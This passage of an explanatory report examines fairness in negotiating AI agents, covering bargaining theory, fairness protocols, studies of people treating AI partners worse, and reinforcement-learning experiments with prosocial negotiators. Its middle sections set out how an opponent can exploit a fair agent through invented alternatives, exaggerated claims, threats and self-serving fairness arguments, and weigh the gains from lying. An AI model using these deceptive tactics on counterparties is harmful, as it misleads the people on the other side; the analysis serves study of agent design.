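| Ann | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 90 | 6 | 20 |
| Cy | 40 | 30 | 50 |

At the start the items are worth 100 in total to their owners. If each item sells for the price halfway between the seller's and buyer's values, Ann sells the bicycle to Ben for 75, the lamp to Cy for 20 and the desk to Cy for 40. The items are then worth 170 in total, the most they can be worth to this group, and none of the three people had to care about anyone else.

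The theorem requires that buyers have enough money and that each person care only about their own items and cash. The agents must also accept any deal that leaves them even slightly better off, and never hold out for a better one. This is a fairly mild kind of selfishness, and an agent that bargains hard would not meet this condition.

The agents may also need complicated deals. Selling one item at a time is enough when a bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values, as in the table, but it can fail when items are worth more together. Estivie and colleagues construct such a case with two items, say a camera and a lens. Dana owns both, but gets 100 from the camera and nothing from the lens. Eli values the pair at 104 and either one alone at 2. Fay values the lens at 101 and has no use for the camera. If Dana sells Eli the lens, the total value rises from 100 to 102, and if Dana then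 sells Eli the camera, it rises to 104. No single-item sale can raise it further, because Eli would lose 102 by giving up either item, while Fay would gain only 101 from the lens and Dana only 100 from the camera. The best allocation, worth 201, gives the camera to Dana and the lens to Fay, but the agents can now reach it only through a deal that moves both items at once.

The theorem also concerns only the total. In the first example, Ann ends up with 135 in cash, while Ben gains 15 and Cy gains 20. Splitting the gain from each sale equally did not correct for Ann owning everything at the start. Selfish agents also won't make a change that helps the worst-off person if somebody else loses more than that person gains. Suppose one allocation gives two people 5 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 3. Switching to the other would raise the minimum from 1 to 2, but the first person would lose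 3 and the second would gain only 2, so no payment could make both want the change.

Estivie and colleagues ran simulations to measure how unequal the results tend to be. Five agents traded between 50 and 150 items, with randomly drawn additive values. The researchers compared the poorest agent's wealth, including cash, with one-fifth of the highest possible total. When buyer and seller split the gain from each trade equally, the poorest agent reached 70% of that share with 60 items and 83% with 150. When the poorer party to each trade took as much as it could while leaving the other slightly better off, the figures were 84% and 96%.

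A stricter rule, which allowed a trade only if payments could leave the buyer and seller equally wealthy while both still gained, did much worse. With 150 items, total value reached half its maximum and the poorest agent got 16% of the benchmark, because the rule blocked most of the useful trades. The poorest agent did far better among ordinary selfish traders. This is good evidence against crude fairness rules but weaker evidence about inequality in real markets, because the program drew everyone's values in the same way and gave no group a lasting disadvantage.

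The selfish traders did worse when items were worth more in combination. With 15 such items, adding a third agent to a group of two reduced the poorest agent's wealth by 65%, whereas an equal share of an unchanged total would have fallen by only 33%. Estivie and colleagues explain that when two agents split every gain equally, the gap between them stays the same, but in a larger group the agents who trade most pull ahead of those who trade little. A group could prevent this by sharing the gain from every trade among all its members. In the first example, Ann, Ben and Cy would each gain 23.3. Ann would still be 100 ahead, and somebody would have to collect the money from those who traded.

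### What private information costs

In Rubinstein's original model, each player knows how patient the other is. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), player 1 doesn't know which of two types its opponent is, and the outcome depends on which type it initially believes is more likely. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* adds the possibility that a bargainer is stubborn and never changes its opening demand. Player 1 then gets almost exactly what it would get from an opponent it knew to be the patient type. Suppose player 1's discount factor is 0.9 and the opponent's is either 0.8 (impatient) or 0.95 (patient). If player 1 knew the opponent's type, it would get 71% from the impatient one and 34% from the patient one. If it can't tell which it faces, it gets about 34% from either, so an agent benefits from hiding that its principal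 is impatient.

Hidden values can prevent a deal altogether, whereas hidden patience mostly affects who gets what. In a model by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, a seller knows what an item costs them to give up, a buyer knows what it is worth to them, and each knows the other's figure only as a random draw from a known range. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two ranges overlap, no set of rules can ensure that selfish parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless the rules force someone to take part at an expected loss or an outsider puts in money.

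The standard example has a value and a cost that are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both parties submit a sealed figure. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. A buyer who raises the bid a little wins some extra trades but pays more in every trade that would have happened anyway, so it pays to bid below one's true value if that value is high enough to make a trade likely. The seller has the opposite incentive. In the equilibrium where both use straight-line rules, the figures are:

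bid = ⅔ × value + 1/12

ask = ⅔ × cost + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable. The average gain per pair of traders is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary, unsubsidized rules would do better on average in this example.

In dollars, suppose both figures for a used bicycle can be anything from 0 to 400. The seller would part with it for 180, and the buyer would pay up to 260. The seller's agent asks for 220 and the buyer's agent bids about 207, so they miss a gain of 80. Neither agent has made a mistake, and each would do worse on average by being more generous. (How often language-model agents reach an impasse in practice is a matter for the experiments described later.)

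An outside platform could make this deal happen by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost of 180 and paying the seller the buyer's reported value of 260. Neither party could gain by lying, because its report wouldn't affect its own price. But the platform would have to cover the difference of 80, and on average its subsidy would equal the entire gain from trade.

The platform could instead post a fixed price of 200 and ask each side to say yes or no. Both would say yes here, and again neither has any reason to lie. Honest reporting is valuable, but getting it with a fixed price means losing some trades. Over the whole range of values and costs, a fixed price realises only 75% of the possible gains. For example, it blocks a sale by someone who wants at least 220 to someone who would pay 390, which the sealed bids would have allowed.

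Losing 16% of the gains may be acceptable if it removes the need to trust anybody. But that figure comes from one example and depends on each agent knowing the range of the other's values. Agents that misjudge the range could lose more.

### Fairness in the protocol

A designer can leave the agents selfish and write fairness into the protocol, meaning the rules under which they negotiate. (Regulating which agents people may deploy is a different kind of intervention, which comes up later.)

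Divide-and-choose is the oldest protocol of this kind. One party divides the goods into two piles and the other picks a pile. Suppose the cluster has 50 daytime hours and 50 nighttime hours, and either firm could use them all. A earns 1 from any hour, while B earns 0.8 by day and 0.2 at night. If A knows nothing about B, its safe choice is two piles of 50 hours. A then earns 50 whichever pile B takes, and B gets at least half of what all the hours are worth to it, so neither firm envies the other.

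The result may still be wasteful. If each pile has 25 day hours and 25 night hours, B earns 25, but it could have had all the day hours and earned 40 without leaving A worse off. If A does know B's profits, it can put 32 day hours in one pile and the other 68 hours in the second. B earns 25.6 from the first pile and only 24.4 from the second, so it takes the first and leaves A with 68 hours. There is still no envy, and this division wastes nothing, but A gets 18 more hours than under the even split because it knows B's profits.

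An arbitrator can avoid the waste by collecting both sides' information and imposing a deal. But selfish agents will distort what they report. If the arbitrator applies the Nash solution, A can gain 10 hours by falsely claiming an alternative worth 20. The Nash solution does remove one incentive to lie, since B gains nothing by doubling or halving all of its claimed profits. Under final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must pick one of them. A side that asks for too much risks losing to a more moderate proposal, so the arbitrator needs only enough information to tell which proposal is more reasonable.

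Two proposals from 2026 would use a neural network as the arbitrator. Both use a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, which starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step. Here the numbers are the two parties' payoffs. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, steer the last steps towards a larger product of gains and away from payoffs below either party's disagreement point. Steering raised the product of gains from 24% to 99% of the Nash solution's product on artificial negotiations, and from 6% to 54% on records of people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip.

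The 54% is hard to interpret because the method assumes that the best available pairs of payoffs lie on a quarter circle. The reported figures imply that its benchmark for the camping data is the best point on that circle. The real options for dividing firewood may be quite different, so a score of 100% would not guarantee that the deal was possible.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) adds two fairness constraints to the requirement that both sides gain. The payoffs must be close to equal, and each party should get at least the value of its favourite half of the issues, rounded up. Singh reports that total welfare is only 1% to 3% lower than under the Nash solution. On the camping data, the gap between the two payoffs falls from 28% of their sum to 2%, and the average shortfall on the second constraint drops from 0.397 to 0.008, on a scale where getting everything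 is worth 1 to each party.

These fairness gains are partly an artefact of how Singh measures them. Each negotiation in the tests has three indivisible issues, so one party gets at most one of them and can't reach the value of its two favourites unless the second is worthless to it. The low figures are for payoffs that the network recommends before a last step converts them into an actual allocation, whereas the figures for the Nash solution are for actual allocations. The welfare loss of 1% to 3% is also for actual allocations, but it is unclear how fair those allocations are.

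Singh also tested the effect of false declarations by randomly swapping each party's two highest declared values and putting the true order into the conversation. A network given the conversation reached slightly higher true welfare than one given only the declarations, but on the human data the conversation gave no clear benefit. The test also doesn't show how well the method would handle agents that choose their lies for profit, because the false reports were random.

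The protocols differ most in how much someone has to reveal, and to whom.

| Protocol | Information it needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-choose | Each party's own values | Each party's own agent, without telling anyone |
| Fixed price | The usual range of costs and values | A marketplace with records of past sales |
| Arbitration by the Nash solution | Both sides' payoffs and disagreement points | The parties, backed by documents such as a rival quote |
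| Network of Singh and colleagues | Both sides' disagreement points, budgets and priorities | The parties, or a firm that runs both agents |
| Network of Singh | Declared values, payoffs without a deal and, optionally, the conversation | The parties and the platform that hosts their talks |

A firm that runs the agents on both sides, as Anthropic did in its trading experiment, already has what each principal has told its agent. It could compute a fair split without revealing either side's secrets to the other. But principals who know the firm does this have a reason to mislead their own agents. A could still gain 10 hours by telling its agent about rented machines that don't exist. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies here as much as it does to sealed bids. As long as selfish principals can walk away and nobody pays them to be honest, a better algorithm can't guarantee that every worthwhile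 trade happens.

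## How can a fair agent be exploited?

Exploiting a fair agent means gaining at its expense by using its concern for fairness. An opponent can do this by lying, and an invented machine rental could mislead a fair agent as easily as it could mislead an arbitrator. An opponent can also refuse to compromise, make threats or argue for a convenient idea of fairness. Some fair agents give everything away even when the opponent does none of these things. Selfish agents are vulnerable to several of the same tactics, so the important comparison is how much worse a fair agent does than a selfish one.

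### Caring about the other side's payoff

In the machine-time example, an hour earns A 1 and B only 0.5. Suppose each side's agent adds *w* times the other side's payoff to its own side's. B's agent then prefers to give A every hour once *w* exceeds 0.5, while A's agent gives up nothing until *w* exceeds 2.

If both firms use agents with a weight of 1, the agents agree at once on (100, 0). A's agent has not lied or bargained hard, and it gives B's interests as much weight as B's agent gives A's. A does not need to know anything for this to happen, and may not realize that B's agent has been generous.

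A can deliberately exploit B's agent when the weight is too small to have this effect by itself. With *w* = 0.3, B's agent keeps its hours if it knows the truth, since it scores an hour for A at 0.3. If A claims to earn 2 per hour, the agent scores the hour at 0.6 and gives all of them away. Any claim above 0.5/*w* works, so A needs only a rough idea of the weight, and if B's agent can't check the claim, A can make a very large one. B can do the same to an agent for A that has a weight of 1, and can get all 80 hours it can use by claiming to earn more than 1 per hour.

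This kind of exaggeration doesn't work on a selfish agent, because it uses B's needs only to predict which offers B will refuse.

### Lying to a fairness rule

An agent that aims for a particular bargaining solution won't give everything away out of sympathy, but it has to calculate that solution from information about B, much of which B supplies. The table shows what B gains from one lie under each of four rules, assuming A's agent believes the lie.

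| Rule that A's agent follows | B's lie | B's hours if honest | B's hours after the lie | Change in A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | An hour earns B 0.25 | 66.7 | 80 | 33.3 to 20 |
| Utilitarian | An hour earns B 2 | 0 | 80 | 100 to 20 |
| Nash | B has an alternative worth 20 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 30 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | B could use all 100 hours | 44.4 | 50 | 55.6 to 50 |

Under the egalitarian rule, B wants to look unproductive. If B claims to earn only 0.25 an hour, it appears to need four hours for each of A's to gain the same amount. A's agent calculates that both firms will gain 20, but B gains 40.

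Under the utilitarian rule, B wants to look productive instead, and it wins the 80 hours by claiming any rate above A's 1 per hour. This lie also defeats the rule's purpose by reducing the firms' combined payoff from 100 to 60.

Under Nash's rule, B gains nothing by misstating its profit per hour, but inventing an alternative worth 20 brings it 20 more hours, and inventing one worth 30 would bring it all 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution appears harder to exploit in the table only because B lied about its capacity there instead. The invented alternative worth 20 would get B 64 hours under that rule. The lie about capacity is safer for B, however, because A will never discover it: B ends up with 50 hours and never has to show that it could use more than 80.

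B needs to know which rule A's agent follows. If B told an egalitarian agent that it earns 2 per hour, B would get 33.3 hours instead of 66.7. B can also claim too much. No possible deal gives B more than 40, so if B claims an alternative worth 50 and A's agent believes the claim, the agent will see no point in continuing.

A selfish agent for A doesn't care how much B gains from an hour, so the lies about profit don't work on it here. (In price negotiations, even a selfish seller asks for more if it thinks the buyer is keen, so buyers have a reason to hide their interest from any seller.) An invented alternative can make a selfish agent offer more, but it gains B less than it would with a fair agent. If equally patient firms take turns making offers, B can expect about 25 anyway, so a selfish agent can ignore a claimed alternative worth 20. A claimed alternative worth 30 would force it to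 offer about 60 hours, whereas an agent that applies Nash's rule would offer 80.

### When both sides lie

Economists have studied what happens if both parties misstate their preferences to a bargaining rule, usually by treating the statements as moves in a game. Each side declares how much it values each possible outcome, the rule turns the two declarations into a deal, and the theorist looks for a pair of declarations that neither side would want to change.

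*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies the division of a single good under Nash's rule. Everybody knows that both parties want more of the good, so each can lie only about its risk aversion. Nash's rule gives less to a risk-averse party, so such a party has an incentive to hide its aversion. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) explains that each party does best to claim as little risk aversion as the game allows, whatever the other party claims, and that the two then divide the good equally.

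Kıbrıs works this out for the country negotiating a tariff with the European Union. Suppose both sides dislike risk to the same degree. If both are honest about this, the tariff is 0.5. If only the country pretends not to mind risk, the tariff rises to 0.66, and if only the Union pretends, it falls to 0.33. If both pretend, the tariff is 0.5 again, so a party loses only when it is honest and the other lies.

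Lying can even correct an unfairness in the rule. If the country really is the more fearful side, honest declarations leave it with a tariff of 0.33, but it can get 0.5 by hiding its fear. A designer who forbids an agent to deceive therefore gives up more when the principal is in a weak position.

When there are several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied this lying game for a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky. The paper proved that every outcome the parties could reach by buying the goods at market prices, with equal budgets and according to their true preferences, is also a possible equilibrium of the lying game. In the earlier case of 50 daytime and 50 nighttime hours, B earns 0.8 an hour by day but little at night. If all hours cost the same, each firm can afford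 50 of them. B buys the daytime hours and A is content with the rest, for payoffs of (50, 40). Neither firm envies the other, since each could have bought the other's hours.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended this to any number of parties who each start with some goods, and to every efficient rule that leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. The choice between such rules may therefore matter less than it seems if everyone lies skilfully. The result holds for equilibria in which the parties claim that every unit of a given good is worth the same to them. In other equilibria, lying can lead to waste, even though the same rule would be efficient if everyone were honest.

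These results are fairly reassuring when both parties lie, but they offer little reassurance about an honest agent that meets a liar. They also depend on limits to what a party can credibly claim. Gómez found that many outcomes become possible when the parties may also pretend to enjoy risk. In one example, two people divide two goods, and the first person is more averse to risk. She gets a third of everything if both are honest, and half if they can lie only by hiding their aversion to risk. If they can also pretend to enjoy risk, she may get anything between a quarter and a half. Whoever commits to a claim first can choose the outcome within that range.

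### Refusing to concede

Commitment also works when nobody uses a formula. B's agent can demand 80 hours and refuse to accept less. If A's agent is sure that B's agent won't give way, it must choose between 20 hours and none, and even a perfectly selfish agent takes the 20.

Caring about B weakens the position of A's agent when it is unsure whether B is bluffing. Suppose it believes that refusing would either make B lower its demand to 50 hours, with probability *p*, or end the talks with nothing for either side. A selfish agent compares 20 from accepting with an expected 50*p* from refusing, so it refuses if *p* is above 0.4. An agent that counts B's payoff fully compares a total of 60 with 75*p*, so it refuses only if *p* is above 0.8. It would give in even if it thought there was a 70% chance that B was bluffing, because an impasse would hurt B too.

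An agent that aims for a particular split and rejects anything worse behaves differently. B can't push it below its target, but if B's agent really can't change its offer, both firms get nothing.

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, asked which of these attitudes would survive if successful bargainers became more common over time. In the model, obstinate bargainers make the same demand whoever they meet, while responsive ones, which Ellingsen calls sophisticated, adapt to what they expect from the opponent. The bargainers can recognize each other's strategies, so an obstinate one benefits from its reputation. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who accept half or more and reject anything less, and the result is an equal split. The 1995 working paper calls this strategy "fair".

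A fair agent can be exploited if it adapts to the other side's demands, so the kind of fairness that survives is stubborn. Suppose an agent always demands 80% of the surplus in a population where everyone else either insists on half or adapts. It gets 80% from those who adapt and nothing from the rest. Once adaptable agents make up more than five-eighths of the population, demanding 80% earns more on average than asking for half. Ellingsen's working paper describes this effect as "flexibility attracts greediness".

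An inflexible bargainer can lose deals when the amount to be divided is uncertain, because its fixed demand may exceed what is available. Ellingsen found that when the amount is uncertain enough, responsive bargainers survive, but greedy ones also appear, so some negotiations fail. The amount at stake in real contracts is usually uncertain, so a designer can't simply copy the strategy that wins when it is known.

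B needs to know almost nothing about A's profits to exploit an adaptable agent this way. B only has to convince A's agent that it won't concede, for instance by publishing its own agent's instructions or by never having conceded before.

### Making failure worse for the other side

Three of the four rules start from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a deal, so B can gain by making that outcome worse for A. The Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that when two people divide a cake and both simply want more, a rule that used only their rankings of the possible shares could treat them differently only because of what each would get without a deal.

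Suppose A really can rent machines worth 20, so that Nash's rule gives B 40 hours. If B rents those machines first and leaves them idle, A has no alternative, and B's share rises to 50 hours under Nash's rule and from 53.3 to 66.7 under the egalitarian rule. B has not lied, and an agent that checks every fact will confirm that A's alternative is gone.

B can also threaten direct harm. Suppose B supplies A with data and could cancel that service, in which case A would lose 20 and B would lose 5. If A's agent assumes B will cancel if talks fail, the disagreement point becomes (−20, −5). B's share rises from 50 to 55 hours under Nash's rule, and from 66.7 to 76.7 under the egalitarian rule. In this example, a threat gains B hours under Nash's rule only if A would lose more than twice as much as B. Under the egalitarian rule, A only has to lose more than B. A threat that would make A lose 20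 and B lose 12 would therefore slightly reduce B's share against a Nash agent, but still gain B about five hours against an egalitarian one.

Threats have no effect on the plain utilitarian rule, which ignores the disagreement point. But the rule can pick a deal that one party would refuse, so Kıbrıs suggests considering only deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal. The disagreement point can then affect the outcome again, and B could get 40 hours by claiming an alternative worth 20.

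A selfish agent can be threatened too, but it has a reason to ask whether B would carry out the threat. If B cancelled the data service after the talks had failed, B would lose 5 and gain nothing. A selfish agent that thinks ahead would therefore ignore the threat, unless B had arranged for the cancellation to happen automatically. A fair agent can also ask whether B would follow through, but it risks putting whatever B announces into its formula and conceding to an empty threat.

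B can exploit an agent that gives weight to B's payoff by threatening to harm itself, which would not work on a selfish agent. Suppose B says it would lose 20 if talks failed, perhaps because it would have to break a contract with a customer. An agent for A with a weight of 1 now refuses the demand for 80 hours only if it is at least 84% sure that B will back down, while a selfish agent still needs to be only 40% sure. The same claim would hurt B if A's agent followed a bargaining solution. B would appear to have more to lose, and would get 30 hours instead of 50 under Nash's rule and 53.3 instead of 66.7 under the egalitarian rule. So B has to know what A's firm depends on if it wants to make a threat, and how A's agent judges fairness if it wants to plead hardship.

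### Arguing for a convenient rule

If a fair agent hasn't settled on a meaning of "fair", an opponent can exploit it without lying or making threats. B can ask for 80 hours and truthfully say that this maximizes the sum of the two firms' payoffs when each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If that fails, B can ask for 66.7, arguing that both firms should gain equally. A could reply that total profit is highest when A gets all 100 hours, or that equal sacrifice gives it 73.3. Each proposal follows from a rule that serious people have defended.

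An agent that tries to be reasonable about the disagreement can still end up with a worse deal. If A's agent starts from Nash's rule and offers to meet B halfway, B can raise its own share from 50 hours to 65 by arguing for the rescaled sum. B would get fewer hours by proposing the egalitarian rule, so an agent has an incentive to propose the most extreme principle that the other side will take seriously.

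Kıbrıs describes a game, devised by Eric van Damme in 1986, in which this tactic fails. Each side announces a bargaining rule. If the two rules pick different deals, the game removes every deal that gives either side more than its own rule gave it, and both rules are applied again to the deals that remain. Suppose A announces Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives A 55.6, and B announces Nash, which gives B 25. After the first removal, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A only 52.6, then 51.3, and A's demand keeps falling towards 50. B's demand stays at 25 because removing other deals doesn't change the Nash solution. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to announce Nash.

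This supports Nash's rule as a common standard, but it depends on a procedure that removes the extreme deals, which ordinary conversation lacks. The game would also get stuck if one side announced Nash's rule and the other the egalitarian rule, since neither rule's choice would change as the other deals were removed.

To use this tactic, B must know enough about both firms' payoffs to see which principle of fairness favours it, and have some idea of what A's agent finds persuasive. The tactic doesn't work on a selfish agent, because a selfish agent has no reason to accept less for the sake of fairness.

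### Do people treat machines less fairly?

How much a fair agent loses depends on how many of its opponents try to exploit it. Many of those opponents will be people, at least for now, and people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls this the machine penalty.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in the United States with 600 in Japan. In one game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Americans cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one, and they felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants treated the two alike. Earlier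 experiments found that people take advantage of machines even when they expect the machines to cooperate, so distrust does not fully explain the American behaviour.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain, some with another person and others with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. A proposer and a responder divided 100 points in up to three rounds of alternating offers, and both lost out if they delayed agreement. A purely selfish responder would have accepted 16 points at the start. The average opening offer was 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI. People offered an even split to a person in 27 of 130 cases and to the AI in 9 of 130.

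The AI accepted 83% of offers below 50, compared with 85% for people who faced a human proposer, so it was not an easier opponent in this respect. But it hurt its own side when it turned down an opening offer. It then offered the human an average of 58 points. If the human accepted, the AI kept 42, and the penalty for delay cut that to about 17. It would have done better to accept the first offer in all 20 of these cases.

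The Osaka result appears to conflict with the earlier finding that people in Japan treat AI and human partners alike. However, the two studies used different games, and the Osaka participants were mostly engineering and other science students, while those in the earlier study were online workers. The Osaka gap is also only 3.5 points. Neither result settles how people in Japan behave.

In these comparisons nobody received the AI's earnings, but a bargaining agent normally works for someone. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* that people are more considerate towards a machine when they know that a person receives its payoff. When people aren't told who gets the money, they tend to believe whatever suits them.

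Fu and colleagues tried this in a third group. Participants learned that, with a probability of one half, their own payment would depend on what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else. They could infer that the AI they faced might be earning money for another participant, though the instructions didn't state this. This made almost no difference to opening offers, which averaged 38.3. But responders accepted 97.6% of the AI's offers below 50, compared with 86.0% when its earnings went to nobody. They seem to have been reluctant to punish a machine when a person might lose money as a result. Each group had only 26 people, who made about five of these decisions each, so the effect needs a larger test.

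This is good news for a principal about the offers its agent makes, but it doesn't help much with the offers the agent receives. Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers already had a strong position and that concern for an unseen person was too weak to make them give it up.

A much larger experiment found little sign that a human principal helps. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three over 12 points, where any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of slightly more deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

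Because people made every decision, the gap can't be due to the way AI systems bargain. When players labelled as human faced one supposed human and one supposed AI, they offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI in their first proposals. In half of the experiment, the researchers described the AI players as delegates acting for a person. The gap was £0.16 per round for supposedly independent AI players and £0.15 for supposed delegates, though the researchers could not quite rule out a modest difference between the two.

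Treating an AI partner worse is not always exploitation in the strict sense. The participants may have expected an AI to accept less, or thought it deserved less, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also didn't clearly profit from choosing an AI partner. In two-player deals, they kept 5.4 points with an AI partner and 5.3 with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

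People may bargain harder as they learn what to expect. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that it would be rational for people to become more aggressive if they come to recognize language models that concede easily. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that exploitation may become normal if rules require AI systems to be cooperative. The experiments don't show this yet. In both the Osaka study and the larger American one, the gap between offers to humans and offers to AI stayed about the same over ten rounds. But ten rounds is a short time to learn an opponent's weaknesses, and neither experiment included an agent that was committed to being fair.

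## What happened when agents were trained to be fair?

Several groups of researchers have trained negotiating agents to be fair. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays thousands of practice negotiations, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored higher. To make the program fair, researchers change how the reward is calculated. The experiments from before 2025 used programs far weaker than today's language models, so their scores are poor guides to current products. They are still useful because two of them changed only the reward and nothing else in the program.

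### Prosocial and selfish contract negotiators

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained pairs of small neural networks to agree on which of six clauses to put in a contract. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each side. For each side, the positive values added up to 12 and the negative ones to −12, and neither side could see the other's values. The agents took turns proposing a whole contract until one repeated the other's proposal or they had made 30 proposals in total.

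A selfish agent's reward was the number of points it scored. A prosocial agent received the same reward, but only if the contract was Pareto-efficient and gave both sides a positive score. Any other contract earned it −0.5, the same as an impasse. This is a weak standard of fairness, because a prosocial agent could still earn 11 points from an efficient contract that gave the other side 1.

On a scale where 1 is the most a side can get, two prosocial agents scored 0.65 and 0.66. Two selfish agents scored 0.54 and 0.69. When a selfish agent faced a prosocial one, the selfish agent scored 0.73 and the prosocial one 0.55. The prosocial pair had the highest combined score, 1.31 out of a possible 1.40, and failed to agree in 4% of negotiations, compared with 12% for the selfish pair.

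The mixed pair did better than the prosocial pair in one respect, reaching a contract that was efficient and good for both sides in 87% of negotiations, compared with 82%. Sunder and colleagues explain that a prosocial agent sometimes proposes clauses that hurt its own side, and a prosocial partner may accept them even if they hurt its side too.

In one example, clause 2 is worth 12 points to A and −6 to B, clause 6 is worth −1 to A and 12 to B, and the other four clauses are bad for both. A contract with only clauses 2 and 6 gives A 11 points and B 6. A's prosocial agent opened by proposing this contract. B's prosocial agent replied by removing clause 2 and adding clause 4, which lowers each side's score by a point, and the contract they agreed on still included clause 4.

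The agents' design helps to explain this. The network decided only how many clauses to change in the last proposal, and a fixed rule then picked the changes that were best for the agent's own side. B's agent had only one useful change available, but its network chose two, so the rule had to add a harmful clause. A's agent couldn't see B's points, and B's proposals suggested that B wanted clause 4. The reward gave neither agent a reason to hold out, because it was no lower for a wasteful contract than for an impasse. A selfish agent loses a point by leaving such a clause in, and the mixed pair agreed on clauses 2 and 6 alone. Agents that could ask each other about clause 4 would probably have avoided the problem too.

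Sunder and colleagues also tested the agents against unfamiliar opponents and against people. The table shows each agent's own score. The prosocial and selfish opponents in the table had each trained with partners of their own kind.

| Agent | Against a prosocial agent | Against a selfish agent | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, trained with a prosocial partner | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
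| Prosocial, trained with a selfish partner | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Selfish, trained with a prosocial partner | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Selfish, trained with a selfish partner | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Selfishness clearly paid against a prosocial agent. Against a selfish one it could backfire: the selfish agent that had trained with a prosocial partner got the lowest score, because 41% of its negotiations with the selfish opponent failed. (The 0.54 comes from two agents that had trained together, which probably helped them.)

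The four agents scored nearly the same against people. The people scored 0.57 to 0.62 with the prosocial agents, but 0.39 to 0.44 with the selfish ones. Prosocial training therefore lowered the agent's score by about 0.02 on average and raised the person's by about 0.18. A selfish agent usually beat the person it faced, but a principal who cares only about their own payoff gains very little from that.

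Thirty-eight of the researchers' colleagues each played three games against every agent. They also received a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had a reason to reject a profitable contract that left them behind the agent. This may have made selfish agents look less effective than they would be against people who just wanted a good deal.

The researchers also trained a fifth agent to choose which of the four to imitate at each turn, rewarding it for the two sides' combined points. It learned to start selfishly and become more generous later, whichever agent it faced. Against people, it scored 0.57 and they scored 0.56, so the more flexible approach did not benefit its own side.

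### Why the training partner matters

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, varied both the reward and the partner that the agent practised with. Their agents chatted in English about how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side valued the items differently and could get at most 10 points. The selfish reward was the agent's own points, and the fair reward subtracted a penalty for inequality in either direction:

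reward = own points − 0.75 × (difference between the two sides' points).

An agent with this reward is indifferent between an 8–4 split and a 5–5 split, since both earn it 5, and it prefers 6–6 to both. The formula avoids the all-or-nothing behaviour that a fixed weight on the other side's payoff produces, because giving raises the agent's reward only while it is ahead. For the two firms that share the computing cluster, this reward would select the egalitarian deal of (33.3, 33.3).

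Chawla and colleagues trained a model to imitate human negotiators, then trained a fair agent and a selfish agent against it. They trained four more agents, each against either the fair agent or the selfish one. About 100 people negotiated with each of the six agents, and each person took part only once.

| Reward | Training partner | People's points | Agent's points | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
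| Fair | Imitation of people | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitation of people | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% |

People averaged 5.73 points with the fair agents and 5.16 with the selfish ones. The fair agents themselves averaged about 5.9 points and the selfish ones about 5.6, a gap that could be due to chance. In the deals that went through, selfish agents averaged more than fair ones (6.79 versus 6.28), but they lost this advantage because they more often ended up with nothing.

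The training partner, an imitation model, explains many of these failures. About 80% of the human conversations in its data had ended in a deal, so it learned to agree to almost anything. In one conversation it accepted a deal worth 0 to itself and 8 to the selfish agent. An agent that practises on such a partner learns that it can keep repeating its demand until the partner gives in.

People don't always give in. In one conversation, the selfish agent that had trained with a fair partner valued a book at 8 points and a hat at 2. The person offered it the book and asked to keep the hat and the balls. The agent kept asking for both the book and the hat until the person walked away, so it lost the 8 points it would have gotten for the book.

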